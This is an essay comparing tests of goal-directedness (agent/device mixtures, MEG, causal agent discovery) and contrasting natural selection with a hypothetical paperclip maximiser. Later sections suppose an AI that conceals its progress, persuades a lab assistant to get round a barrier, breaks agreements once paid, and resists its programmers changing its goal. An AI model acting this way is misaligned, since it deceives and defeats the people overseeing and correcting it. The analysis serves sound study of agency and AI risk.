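Sometimes we have only a record of what a system did. We can then apply Dennett's intentional stance and check whether the system did what would be rational if it had certain goals and beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict what something will do from its parts and the laws of physics. He holds that a system we can reliably predict with the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and that there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent. The question then is which stance predicts the system better, and several researchers have tried to answer it with a calculation.

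### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at every step. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what has happened so far. They describe an *agent* by a goal, and derive its outputs from the actions that best serve that goal. Since real agents make mistakes, they assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes some other action. They then average over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

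An observer doesn't know beforehand which device or which goal to try. The observer therefore gives every possible device a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and averages the devices' predictions. This average is called a *mixture*. If device d has weight w_d, then

M(device) = Σ w_d × (probability that d gives to the observed outputs)

M(agent) is the same kind of average over goals. If the observer starts by thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

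P(agent) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

For example, if the mixture of goals gave the observed behaviour a probability of 4% and the mixture of devices gave it 1%, the probability that the system is an agent would be 80%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze with four coloured balloons in it. Their agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices could react only to the last move and to whatever was directly in front (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). With four possible moves in each of these 24 situations, there are about 280 trillion different devices, before allowing for randomness.

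The device mixture learns from the triangle's earlier moves. When the triangle is in a situation for the first time, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle always makes the same move there, the mixture gives that move 2/5 the next time, then 3/6, then 4/7. Suppose the triangle runs in a circle for 25 steps, always turning from up to right, right to down, down to left and left to up. It will be in one of these four situations seven times and in each of the others six times. The device mixture gives the whole run a probability of about 1 in 71 million, which is much higher than the 1 in 1,126 trillion from guessing every move at random.

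Numbers like these are easier to compare as *negative log likelihoods*, which means −ln(probability). A lower score is better, and each point of difference makes the behaviour about 2.7 times more or less probable. Our imaginary circle scores 18.1 with the device mixture and 34.7 with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues report these scores:

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
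| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling triangle is clearly a device on this test, because the four goals predict its movements worse than random guessing does. The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. The triangle that takes a roundabout route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds that it is an agent are higher, at about 98,000 to 1. Its balloon was hard to reach, and a long walk mostly towards it is strong evidence of agency despite the mistakes. Neither mixture predicts the random triangle well. Guessing would have scored 138.6, and the device mixture does so little better than the agent mixture that the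 probability of an agent is still 8%.

A system can count as an agent here without planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves directly from the board position, which plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. Hubinger and colleagues would not call this part an optimiser, because it doesn't search.

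### What the observer brings to the test

These results depend heavily on which devices and goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues say that the wall-following triangle may seem to want to avoid walls, but seems less like an agent once we notice that it follows the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They are probably right, but their scores don't test this, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The triangle's score of 45.55 shows only that it wasn't trying to reach a balloon.

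In another of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle sets off towards one balloon, then turns round and goes to a different one. The device mixture scores 64.49, where lower is better. The agent mixture scores 92.14 if it assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, so the triangle looks like a device. If the agent can change its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent mixture's score improves to 30.30, and the same moves make the triangle almost certainly an agent. The observer therefore has to know already whether people and animals often change their minds.

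We could try to avoid such choices by including every device and every goal that a computer program can describe. In *Solomonoff's prior*, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. But one of those programs is a planner, which takes any goal and works out what to do. If "it wants the red balloon" predicts a system well, then so does the device "run the planner with the red balloon as the goal", which is longer only by the length of the planner. The reverse is also roughly true. If a short program predicts what the system does, we can describe the system as an agent whose goal is to do whatever that program would do. So however long we watch, neither description can become much more probable than the other.

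Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, since planning is slow. But this may create the opposite problem, where everything starts to look like an agent, because the penalty counts the time a device spends planning but not the time an agent spends on the same planning. They propose to compensate by counting the length of each goal twice. That may work, but the correction is not derived from the data.

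### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying systems as either agents or devices. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. This measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

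To calculate it, we need to know what to expect from a system that pursues a goal with a given amount of skill. Among all the ways of behaving that achieve a certain average utility, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random one, so as not to assume anything except that level of success. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, this means that the probability of choosing option d is proportional to

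e^(β × expected utility of d)

The number β measures skill. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. If there are n options and q(d) is the probability that this model gives to option d, then

MEG = the largest average of log q(d) − log(1/n) that any β can give

where the average is over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms before choosing β.

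Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The best value of β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model then predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average of log q is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. The score should not depend on the scale of the utility function, since that scale is arbitrary.

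A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say that we could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave out the sign for simplicity. The sign matters for natural selection. Suppose we treat the direction in which a type's share changes as the decision, and mean fitness as the utility. With fixed fitnesses, the change always raises mean fitness, which gives a score of 0.69 per generation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the change always lowers mean fitness, and the score is again 0.69. A high score therefore means that mean fitness is a good guide to what the population will do next, not that selection raises mean fitness.

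MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares, where the task is to get from one top corner to the other without being blown off a cliff. When one square counted as the goal, the best way of moving scored 37.8. The score fell to 21.4 with two goal squares and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Extra goal squares make the task easier, and success at an easy task is weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. They also had a neural network search for the utility function that best fitted the same movements, and this score stayed between 32 and 36 however many squares counted as the goal. The best route always led to the nearest goal squares, so the movements fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares better than the real goal of reaching any goal square.

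The measure also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. Suppose a mouse can influence whether it gets the cheese only by going through a door. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its behaviour must then be at least as goal-directed towards the door as towards the cheese. This can be useful, because an agent with plans for next week will already look goal-directed about tomorrow. But the scores can't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to go through the door.

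The choice of outcomes affects the result even more. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, everything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, just as we can give a utility function to a rock. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting us leave those actions out. A low score may also mean we measured the wrong variables, and they recommend reading MEG as the amount of evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

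### Would it have done something else?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, so from its behaviour alone we could mistake it for something that is trying to stop water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because in a wider pipe it would stay the same size and let water through.

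The paper's main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it chooses three times out of four and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left now gives it a 70% chance. If the mouse has had time to learn about the change and switches to left, it is choosing for the sake of the result.

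To find out what the mouse is ultimately after, Kenton and colleagues cut some of the causal links. Suppose somebody gives the mouse cheese, or doesn't, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then being in the right place was only a means to getting cheese. This is how their test can tell whether the mouse is ultimately after the cheese or the door. They also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effects at all. If it didn't stop, the ice might be influencing its movements in some way that has nothing to do with what those movements bring about.

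An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But engineers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs that learn by trial and error. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different program in a different environment, but they generally don't count a finished program that no longer learns.

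### Does natural selection pass?

We can apply Kenton and colleagues' test to natural selection, though they don't do so themselves. In a hypothetical population of hares on a snowy plain, each hare is born white or brown, stays that colour for life, and has young of the same colour. Hawks easily spot a brown hare on snow, so 99% of the hares are white. Then the snow melts for good, and a brown hare leaves 1.1 young for every one that a white hare leaves.

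The hares that are alive when the snow melts fail the test, because they don't change colour. But over generations the population does change, and brown hares become the majority after 49 generations. The population's colour responds to the ground because colour affects reproduction. If the hawks had hunted by smell, colour would not have affected survival, and the share of brown hares would have changed only by chance after the snow melted. If changing over many generations counts as adapting, selection passes the test, and reproduction is its goal.

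Kenton and colleagues would probably have to count natural selection as an agent. Their mouse may learn about the ice by slipping on it in many trials, and they look at its behaviour once the learning has settled down. They also accept a training process as an agent. Selection responds only after a great many white hares have died, whereas a person who hears that the snow is about to melt can buy a brown coat in advance. This difference is important, but they don't include it in their definition.

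A better reason for doubt is that selection often adapts badly. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes that agents always make the best response to a change. In the earlier example, the population stayed at the genes ab although every animal would have been fitter with AB. If AB became the better combination only recently, because the environment changed, something choosing genes to make animals fit would switch to AB, but selection leaves the population at ab. Yet if we run selection again from a population that is nearly all AB, it stays at AB. So when we re-run selection, we also have to specify the population it starts from.

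Even when natural selection passes the test, the test does not give it a single goal. The procedure groups decisions that serve the same goal, so it would find at least two agents in an arms race between foxes and rabbits. This count isn't always reliable. Kenton and colleagues admit that the procedure also merges a person and a robot assistant into one agent if both have exactly the same goal. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one learning program, a part that chooses actions relies on another part that predicts rewards. These count as two agents with different goals in a detailed model but as one agent in a coarser model.

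MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal test, point out a related weakness. The test requires someone to separate ordinary events, such as where the mouse goes, from *mechanisms*, such as the rule by which it decides, but doesn't explain how. Whether a causal model contains an agent can therefore depend on whether we label some of its variables as mechanisms. For example, we can treat the changing share of brown coats among the hares as a series of events in one long history, which leaves no rule that could adapt. We can also treat it as a rule for choosing coats that selection revises whenever the ground changes, and nothing about the hares determines which treatment is right.

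### One behaviour, many goals

Even if we know that a system is an agent and exactly what it would do in every situation, we may still be unable to tell what it wants. In 2018, the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divided an agent into a *reward function*, which specifies how good things are for it, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. For example, a mouse that goes to the cheese might like cheese and plan well. It might also hate cheese and plan so badly that it always does the worst thing for itself. Or its planner might send it to the cheese regardless of what it likes.

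The obvious reply is that these alternatives are absurd, and that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Suppose we can describe the true planner and the true reward function together in K bits. If we run that planner on that reward function, we get the behaviour, so we can describe the behaviour in K bits plus one short instruction. From the behaviour, a few more instructions give us three false explanations:

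- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this behaviour;
- a perfect planner, with a reward for doing exactly this;
- a perfectly bad planner, with a penalty for doing exactly this.

Each false explanation is at most slightly more complicated than the true one, and the extra complexity stays the same however complicated the agent is. A false explanation may even be simpler, because the true one also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the behaviour itself doesn't contain that information.

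We can still know what others want, but only if we assume something about how agents go wrong, and we can't get that assumption from behaviour and simplicity alone. For other people, we can base it on our knowledge of ourselves. The tests in this section have it built in. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action and makes its mistakes at random, and MEG is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The mouse that scores 0.69 for running away from cheese is a small example of the same problem, because "it hates cheese and plans well" and "it loves cheese and plans terribly" predict the same movements.

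Allowing for beliefs as well as goals widens the choice of interpretations further. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret a system by attributing to it both a goal and a view of the world, which need not be correct. The goal is always for a certain event, called success, to happen at least once. An interpretation is acceptable if no system could do better in the world this one supposedly believes in.

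One example shows that a sensible interpretation of a system's behaviour may not be the only one that fits. A system makes a first attempt at a task, which succeeds 90% of the time, but it can't tell whether it has succeeded. It would need to do A to succeed again if the first attempt worked, and B to succeed if it failed. Since one success is enough, it should always do B. An observer who sees it do B could reasonably conclude that it thinks it has probably succeeded already and is guarding against the possibility that it failed. But a system that was certain it had failed would also do B.

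They show that every system has at least one acceptable interpretation, and usually many. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), contains the proofs. It shows that a system's behaviour is the only best way to pursue some goal if and only if the behaviour involves no randomness. If there is no randomness, we can interpret the system as believing that it will lose all hope of success if it ever departs from its actual behaviour. A system that randomises between several ways of acting can't be doing uniquely well, because each of those ways on its own would do just as well. A clockwork toy therefore has a goal for which its behaviour is the only best option, while a person who sometimes tosses a coin may not.

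McGregor and colleagues conclude that no feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other things, which challenges Orseau's test. However, they say that their framework cannot yet rank one interpretation above another, whereas Dennett's point was that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They also doubt that it would ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does.

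### Missing cheese and rival mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is more pessimistic, arguing that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Some of its examples concern MEG. If we put a hungry mouse in a maze with no cheese, all its movements are equally good for getting cheese, so nothing distinguishes searching from wandering. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether it wanted to be swallowed.

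MEG gives a score of 0 in the first case, and also in the second if all that matters is whether the mouse ends up in the hole. This seems right if we take 0 to mean "no evidence" rather than "no goal", since the mouse in the empty maze would eat cheese if it found any. A behavioural test can detect a goal only if the surroundings give the system some chance to pursue it, so we have to put cheese in the maze to learn more about the hungry mouse.

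The example with two mice raises a more serious problem. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If they are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What either mouse should do depends on how the other decides, but MEG assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a limit on what we can compute, and the paper says that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. But it means the measure works worst where many living things interact, as they do whenever an organism's fitness depends on its neighbours.

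In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems. In one experiment they generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, worked out the best behaviour for a random set of rewards in half of them, and chose the behaviour at random in the other half. The most useful clue for telling the two apart was whether the system ever stayed in one state, which was less common when its behaviour was goal-directed. In another experiment they trained copies of a language model on feedback about either one word-piece in each text or all of them. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems.

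The reason for this comparison is that rare rewards should favour systems that look far ahead. But a classifier that detects rare rewards does not necessarily detect goals. Someone had to choose which systems to give it as examples of goal-directedness, and that choice depends on the disputed question of what counts as a goal.

### Forecasts and hindsight

The scores are still meaningful. Orseau and colleagues calculate theirs by adding up a series of forecasts, each based only on earlier moves. This protects the score against goals that we make up afterwards, like the one we might give to tossed coins. The goal of making exactly those 25 moves fits the circling triangle perfectly. But if an observer gives equal weight beforehand to the goal of making each possible series of 25 moves, the mixture of these goals scores 34.7, which is no better than guessing, while the device mixture scored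 about 18. McGregor and colleagues are right that the made-up goal exists, but it gives no advantage when the observer has to weight the goals before seeing the behaviour.

The contest tells us only about the goals and rules included in it. It can show that wanting a balloon predicts one triangle's behaviour far better than simple reactions do, and another's far worse. We can then test the claim again by moving the balloon. The causal test is similarly useful, even if we never agree on whether selection is an agent. It correctly separates changes that the hares' colour will respond to, such as melting snow, from those it won't, such as melting snow where hawks hunt by smell. Anyone who wants to influence the hares' colour needs to know this.

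The scores don't show how a system produces its behaviour. A table listing the move that a certain chess program would make in every possible position would play identically to the program, so every test in this section that relies on their moves would give both the same result. But reversing one sign in the program would make it play to lose, while making the table do so would require rewriting almost every line.

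## How does an agent with alien values differ from an indifferent process?

Natural selection and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could both destroy people without hating them. Protecting people from them would still require different methods, because the machine compares possible futures before it acts and selection doesn't. This difference affects how far ahead each can look, how each responds to an obstacle, whether anyone can bargain with it, whether it defends its goal, and whether we owe it anything.

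### Looking ahead

A paperclip maximiser would open a mine that produced nothing for ten years if it expected enough paperclips afterwards. Natural selection can't favour a gene on the grounds that it will be useful in ten years. It can only spread genes that already help their carriers to reproduce, and it spreads them slowly.

Suppose a mutation appears in one member of a population of N animals, each with one copy of the gene, and carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the others. By the selection equation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s in every generation. It starts at about 1/N, and by the time only one non-carrier remains it is about N, so it has to grow by a factor of N². If s is small, this takes roughly

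2 ln(N) / s generations

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A population five times as large needs only about 107 more. A gene with a 1% advantage in a population of a million needs 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. These figures assume that the gene does spread. A new mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading, because most new mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare.

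Yudkowsky contrasts the spread of a gene with a market, where investors quickly put money into a business that earns high returns and rivals copy it. A gene has no investors or imitators, so it spreads slowly, as if Henry Ford had to sell one car to buy the parts for 1.01 more, and repeat this until he had a million cars.

Natural selection also has difficulty producing genes that depend on each other. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the animals have A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. Selection doesn't save B for when A is common. A programmer, by contrast, can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she knows what each part is for before the others exist.

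When half the animals have A, B already has an average advantage of 2.5%, so Yudkowsky is a little too strict in saying that B can begin to spread only once A is established throughout the population. Genes that don't depend on each other can also spread at the same time. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) discusses a calculation that wrongly requires every gene to improve in the same generation, which would take a number of years with more than 34,000 digits. The genes that improve first can spread before useful mutations occur in the others.

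Selection can also favour caution, which looks a lot like foresight. In an example from *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that applies evolutionary theory to agents, a tribe can live in a garden or on a heath. In the garden it multiplies tenfold in a typical generation, but each generation has a 1% chance of a plague that kills everyone. On the heath it always grows by 10%. Average growth is much higher in the garden, where the population multiplies by 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 per generation. But a tribe that stays there has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000, so in the long run only tribes that avoid gardens are left.

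This works only if the cautious tribes survive until the plague comes. If both kinds of tribe started equally common and competed for enough food to support a million people, the garden tribes would crowd out the others in about seven generations. According to the post, simple bet-hedging is common in biology, but more spectacular sacrifices of individuals' interests to their lineage's future seem rare. Selection produces caution only after plagues kill the tribes that took the risk, whereas a planner who knew the odds could choose the heath before the first plague.

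### Getting past an obstacle

For *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym, Lieberman and colleagues filmed bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. They filled a dish measuring 120 cm by 60 cm with bands of black jelly containing different amounts of a drug, and covered it with a softer layer that bacteria could swim through. The outermost bands contained no drug. In the trimethoprim dish, the bands further in had 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the smallest dose that stops the original bacteria from growing. In the ciprofloxacin dish, the multiples were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000.

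The researchers put *E. coli* in the outermost bands. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose at which they couldn't grow, and stopped there until a more resistant mutant appeared at the border. Its descendants then spread across the next band, and the same thing happened at the next border. The bacteria adapted to the highest dose of trimethoprim in 10 days, by which time they were 10,000 times as resistant, and to the highest dose of ciprofloxacin in 12 days, by which time they were 100,000 times as resistant. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment of this kind, in which *E. coli* reached the highest dose of ampicillin within 9 days and became more than 400 times as resistant.

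When Baym and colleagues put a drug-free band right next to a very high dose, the bacteria never got across, however determined to reach the middle they may look in the film. They did cross when a band with a moderate dose lay in between, because partly resistant mutants could multiply there until some of them mutated again. The most resistant bacteria often appeared behind the front, hemmed in by relatives that had already used up the food. When the researchers moved some of these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the bacteria at the front could not, but the population had no way of sending them there itself.

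Suppose a planning agent controlled the bacteria and wanted to reach the middle. It could find out which drug was there and prepare for the highest dose before reaching it. It could hide its progress, whereas the camera recorded every advance the bacteria made. If it expected the researchers to respond with a second drug, it might hold back its resistant cells until it had enough to succeed anyway. It could also look for a route that didn't involve resistance, such as persuading a lab assistant to carry a sample across.

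Selection does produce deception. Some moths look like bark because birds ate the ones that were easier to see, but nothing hid the new colouring until the right moment. A large gap between doses was enough to stop the bacteria, but we couldn't rely on a single barrier like that against an opponent that studies it and looks for a way round.

### Threats, promises and trade

Suppose the paperclip maximiser is considering a war against people, which it has a 60% chance of winning. If it wins it can make a million paperclips, and if it loses it can make none, so fighting would yield 600,000 paperclips on average. If people offer it enough steel for 700,000 paperclips in return for peace, it should accept if it is at least 86% sure of getting the steel. A credible threat to melt down its existing paperclips if it attacks would make the offer more attractive. But once the machine has the steel,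 it will attack anyway if it expects to gain by doing so. People therefore need some way to ensure that it expects fewer paperclips from breaking the agreement than from keeping it.

Doctors can't make bacteria an offer of this kind. They can change which bacteria reproduce, but the population responds only to drugs it encounters. Announcing that the hospital will switch to ciprofloxacin next month has no effect on the bacteria. A threat against an agent works best when nobody has to carry it out, but a penalty affects selection only if somebody imposes it, usually on many generations. Bacteria also can't promise anything in return, and a strain that becomes harmless may still have harmful descendants.

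### Defending the goal

Suppose the machine's programmers plan to make it want staples instead of paperclips. It predicts that it will make a million paperclips if it stops them and none if it doesn't. It judges both futures by its present goal, as Bostrom argued, so it would give up 400,000 paperclips to prevent the change. To do this, it needs a model of the world that includes itself and its programmers. A chess program also has a goal and searches for ways to achieve it, but it considers only positions on the board, so it will not resist a programmer who reverses its scoring.

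Natural selection has no goal to protect. Baym and colleagues found that mutations that made bacteria resistant to a drug often made them grow less well. If someone moved such bacteria to a dish without the drug, faster-growing mutants would tend to replace them, even if those mutants were less resistant. Nothing in the population would try to bring the drug back to keep resistance useful.

Living things protect their genes from change, but they don't protect the rule that better-copied genes become more common. Bacteria, for example, have an enzyme that proofreads newly copied DNA, but this preserves whatever genes the bacterium has, and selection doesn't always preserve the proofreading. In the trimethoprim experiments, lineages with a faulty proofreading gene arose independently at least six times and reached the highest dose at about the same time as the others. The rule itself isn't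 written in any gene, so no organism could protect it, and it needs no protection because, as the discussion of retargetability showed, nobody can edit it.

### Should we compromise with either?

People who want different things often look for a compromise. If evolution "wants" reproduction, perhaps people should give it some. In one online discussion, somebody mentioned a person who planned to spend about 1% of any vast future resources on finding out what evolution was trying to do and doing some of it, for instance by putting a large pile of DNA on a planet. The person partly wanted to be someone who treats a creator well, whoever or whatever it turns out to be.

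Most people see no need to compromise with natural selection. Selection has no experiences, so our generosity can't make anything better for it. It can't reciprocate or punish us for refusing. Many of its results are also horrible, such as wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside. And it is unclear what the compromise would be, because selection has no unified purpose. There is no fact about whether it would prefer the planet to have more fox DNA or more rabbit DNA.

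The paperclip maximiser may have a better claim to consideration than an indifferent process. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of essays about how people should treat beings with different values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that being nice to others includes giving some weight to what they want simply because they want it. He imagines a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their money on paperclips. They may be odd, but stopping them would be as intolerant as stopping someone from collecting stamps.

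Carlsmith then supposes that these people become very powerful by fair means, and turn most of the galaxies into paperclips while leaving everyone else safe and comfortable. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But it would be a different kind of wrong from killing people for their atoms, and wouldn't justify violence in the way self-defence does. So a paperclip maximiser that attacks us, like an enemy soldier, can have some claim to consideration without having any right to our atoms.

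Much depends on whether preferences matter morally without consciousness. A machine could represent a goal and pursue it skilfully without being conscious. If only conscious experience matters morally, such a machine would have no more claim to moral consideration than selection does. Carlsmith is more open than most people to giving it some consideration anyway. He doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough to settle which beings matter, and points out that aliens with a slightly different concept might decide that *we* don't. But he then needs another reason to exclude thermostats. He tentatively suggests that a being's claim depends on how agent-like and intelligent it is, and on whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances, though he admits that this is vague. On either view, selection seems to have no claim, since it has no experiences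 and no preferences over which it could bargain.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Dennett has long argued that minds work in much the same way as natural selection. Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, says that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming more intelligence, for example by putting a clever little man at the controls of the brain. He takes Darwin's theory as the model of an explanation that avoids this. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, summarises Dennett's view as the claim that whenever anything becomes better adapted, a process of generating variations and testing them must be responsible. Dennett later described four kinds of creature that do this in different ways:

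- *Darwinian* creatures adapt only by mutation and selection over generations.
- *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions during their lives and repeat those that bring rewards.
- *Popperian* creatures test actions in their heads first. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this lets our theories "die in our stead".
- *Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use language and other social tools to learn from what others have already tested.

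On this view, the paperclip maximiser runs a fast form of selection internally, generating plans and discarding the ones that score badly. When it runs out of relevant knowledge, it may generate plans as blindly as mutation generates variants. Some people conclude that all intelligence is partly blind search and that evolution differs only in being blinder.

This may be right about where new ideas come from, but where they are tested also matters a great deal. Selection tests a variant by whether it survives, while a planner tests a plan by predicting its results. If a prisoner thinks of 1,000 ways to escape and rejects 999 of them, the guards see at most one attempt, whereas Baym's camera could record the bacteria's failures as well as their successes. A planner can also predict future events, such as the delivery of promised steel or a change to its own goal. It can therefore bargain and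 defend its goal, even if its ideas arise as randomly as mutations. This advantage depends on accurate predictions. A prisoner who is wrong about how the lock works has to learn by trial and error, like a Skinnerian creature.

Godfrey-Smith thinks testing actions internally is a demanding step. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to decide which new actions to try, a standard that would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that an animal could do this merely by learning that one event follows another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that food followed the bell, without assessing the consequences of its own actions.

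Suppose the wind shakes a branch and some fruit falls. An animal that learns only associations will expect fruit the next time the wind blows. A Skinnerian animal may shake the branch by chance, get some fruit, and do it again. An animal that understands causes can see the wind shake the branch and realise it could do the same. In 2014 the psychologist Alex Taylor and his colleagues tested New Caledonian crows for this kind of understanding with a puzzle box. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but missed the shortcuts, which two-year-old children found. Godfrey-Smith thinks it isn't clear that any animals other than people can fully test their actions in advance, though some mammals and birds might.

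Dennett (2019) concedes that he had said too little about how evolution could produce each kind of creature from the one before. He also agrees that the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is roughly where the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan thought a new kind of mind was necessary. The step may still have been gradual, since an animal could predict a few consequences of its actions before it could predict many. If so, systems will also differ by degree in how well they can conceal their plans, bargain or protect their goals. But selection predicts nothing, so it can't do these things to any degree.

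### One root for two fears

Carlsmith thinks the fear of nature and the fear of a paperclip maximiser have a common source. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among wild bears until one ate him. The *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series* quotes Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about Treadwell and saw in the bears' faces "only the overwhelming indifference of nature". Carlsmith finds a similar attitude in Yudkowsky's writing and calls it "deep atheism". A deep atheist doesn't trust God, nature or intelligence to be good.

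The reasoning is similar for an agent with alien values and an indifferent process. If no good God made the world, we have no reason to assume in advance that what exists will be good. Suppose good things are rare arrangements of matter, as sandcastles are of sand. An indifferent process will then hardly ever produce one, just as shaking a box of sand will hardly ever produce a sandcastle. On this view, which Carlsmith puts as "Mind is just Nature, organized and amplified," intelligence alone doesn't improve the odds, because it helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't determine what they are. A cleverer paperclip maximiser would just make more paperclips.

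Carlsmith says the argument depends on what counts as good. If goodness were only the absence of suffering, almost any box of sand would qualify. Some philosophers also think there are moral truths any sufficiently intelligent being would discover, although a machine might discover them and not care. Where we have evidence, we can use it instead of relying on odds, and it is sometimes less grim than people claim. Yudkowsky wrote that when a biologist bred beetles for small populations, the adults evolved to eat more eggs and larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cited and found that these beetles ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control group.

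The common root explains why we shouldn't expect selection or the machine to look after us, but not how we should deal with them. Carlsmith relies on comparisons between the machine and other agents. His shortest argument for worrying about AI is that it would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than ours, though he says this argument is far from airtight. Elsewhere he describes the problem as agents with different values competing for power, which is familiar from human history. People manage such conflicts with laws, borders and treaties, none of which would affect the bacteria in Baym's dish.

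Markets and thermostats show that the five points of comparison don't always go together. A thermostat keeps the heater on in a room with an open window, but it will never try to close the window. A market can respond to expected events because its traders do. If they expect a poor coffee harvest, the price rises before the harvest fails, and if a government bans coffee, some traders will look for ways to smuggle it. But the government can negotiate only with the traders, because the market has no preferences of its own.

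| | Natural selection | Market | Thermostat | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | None, though cautious lineages may outlast others | Traders look ahead, and prices reflect their forecasts | None | As good as its predictions |
| Response to an obstacle | Variants that can get past it spread | Traders look for ways round it | Repeats the same action | Plans a way round it, perhaps in secret |
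| Bargaining | Impossible | Possible with traders, but not with the market itself | Impossible | Possible if both sides can rely on the deal |
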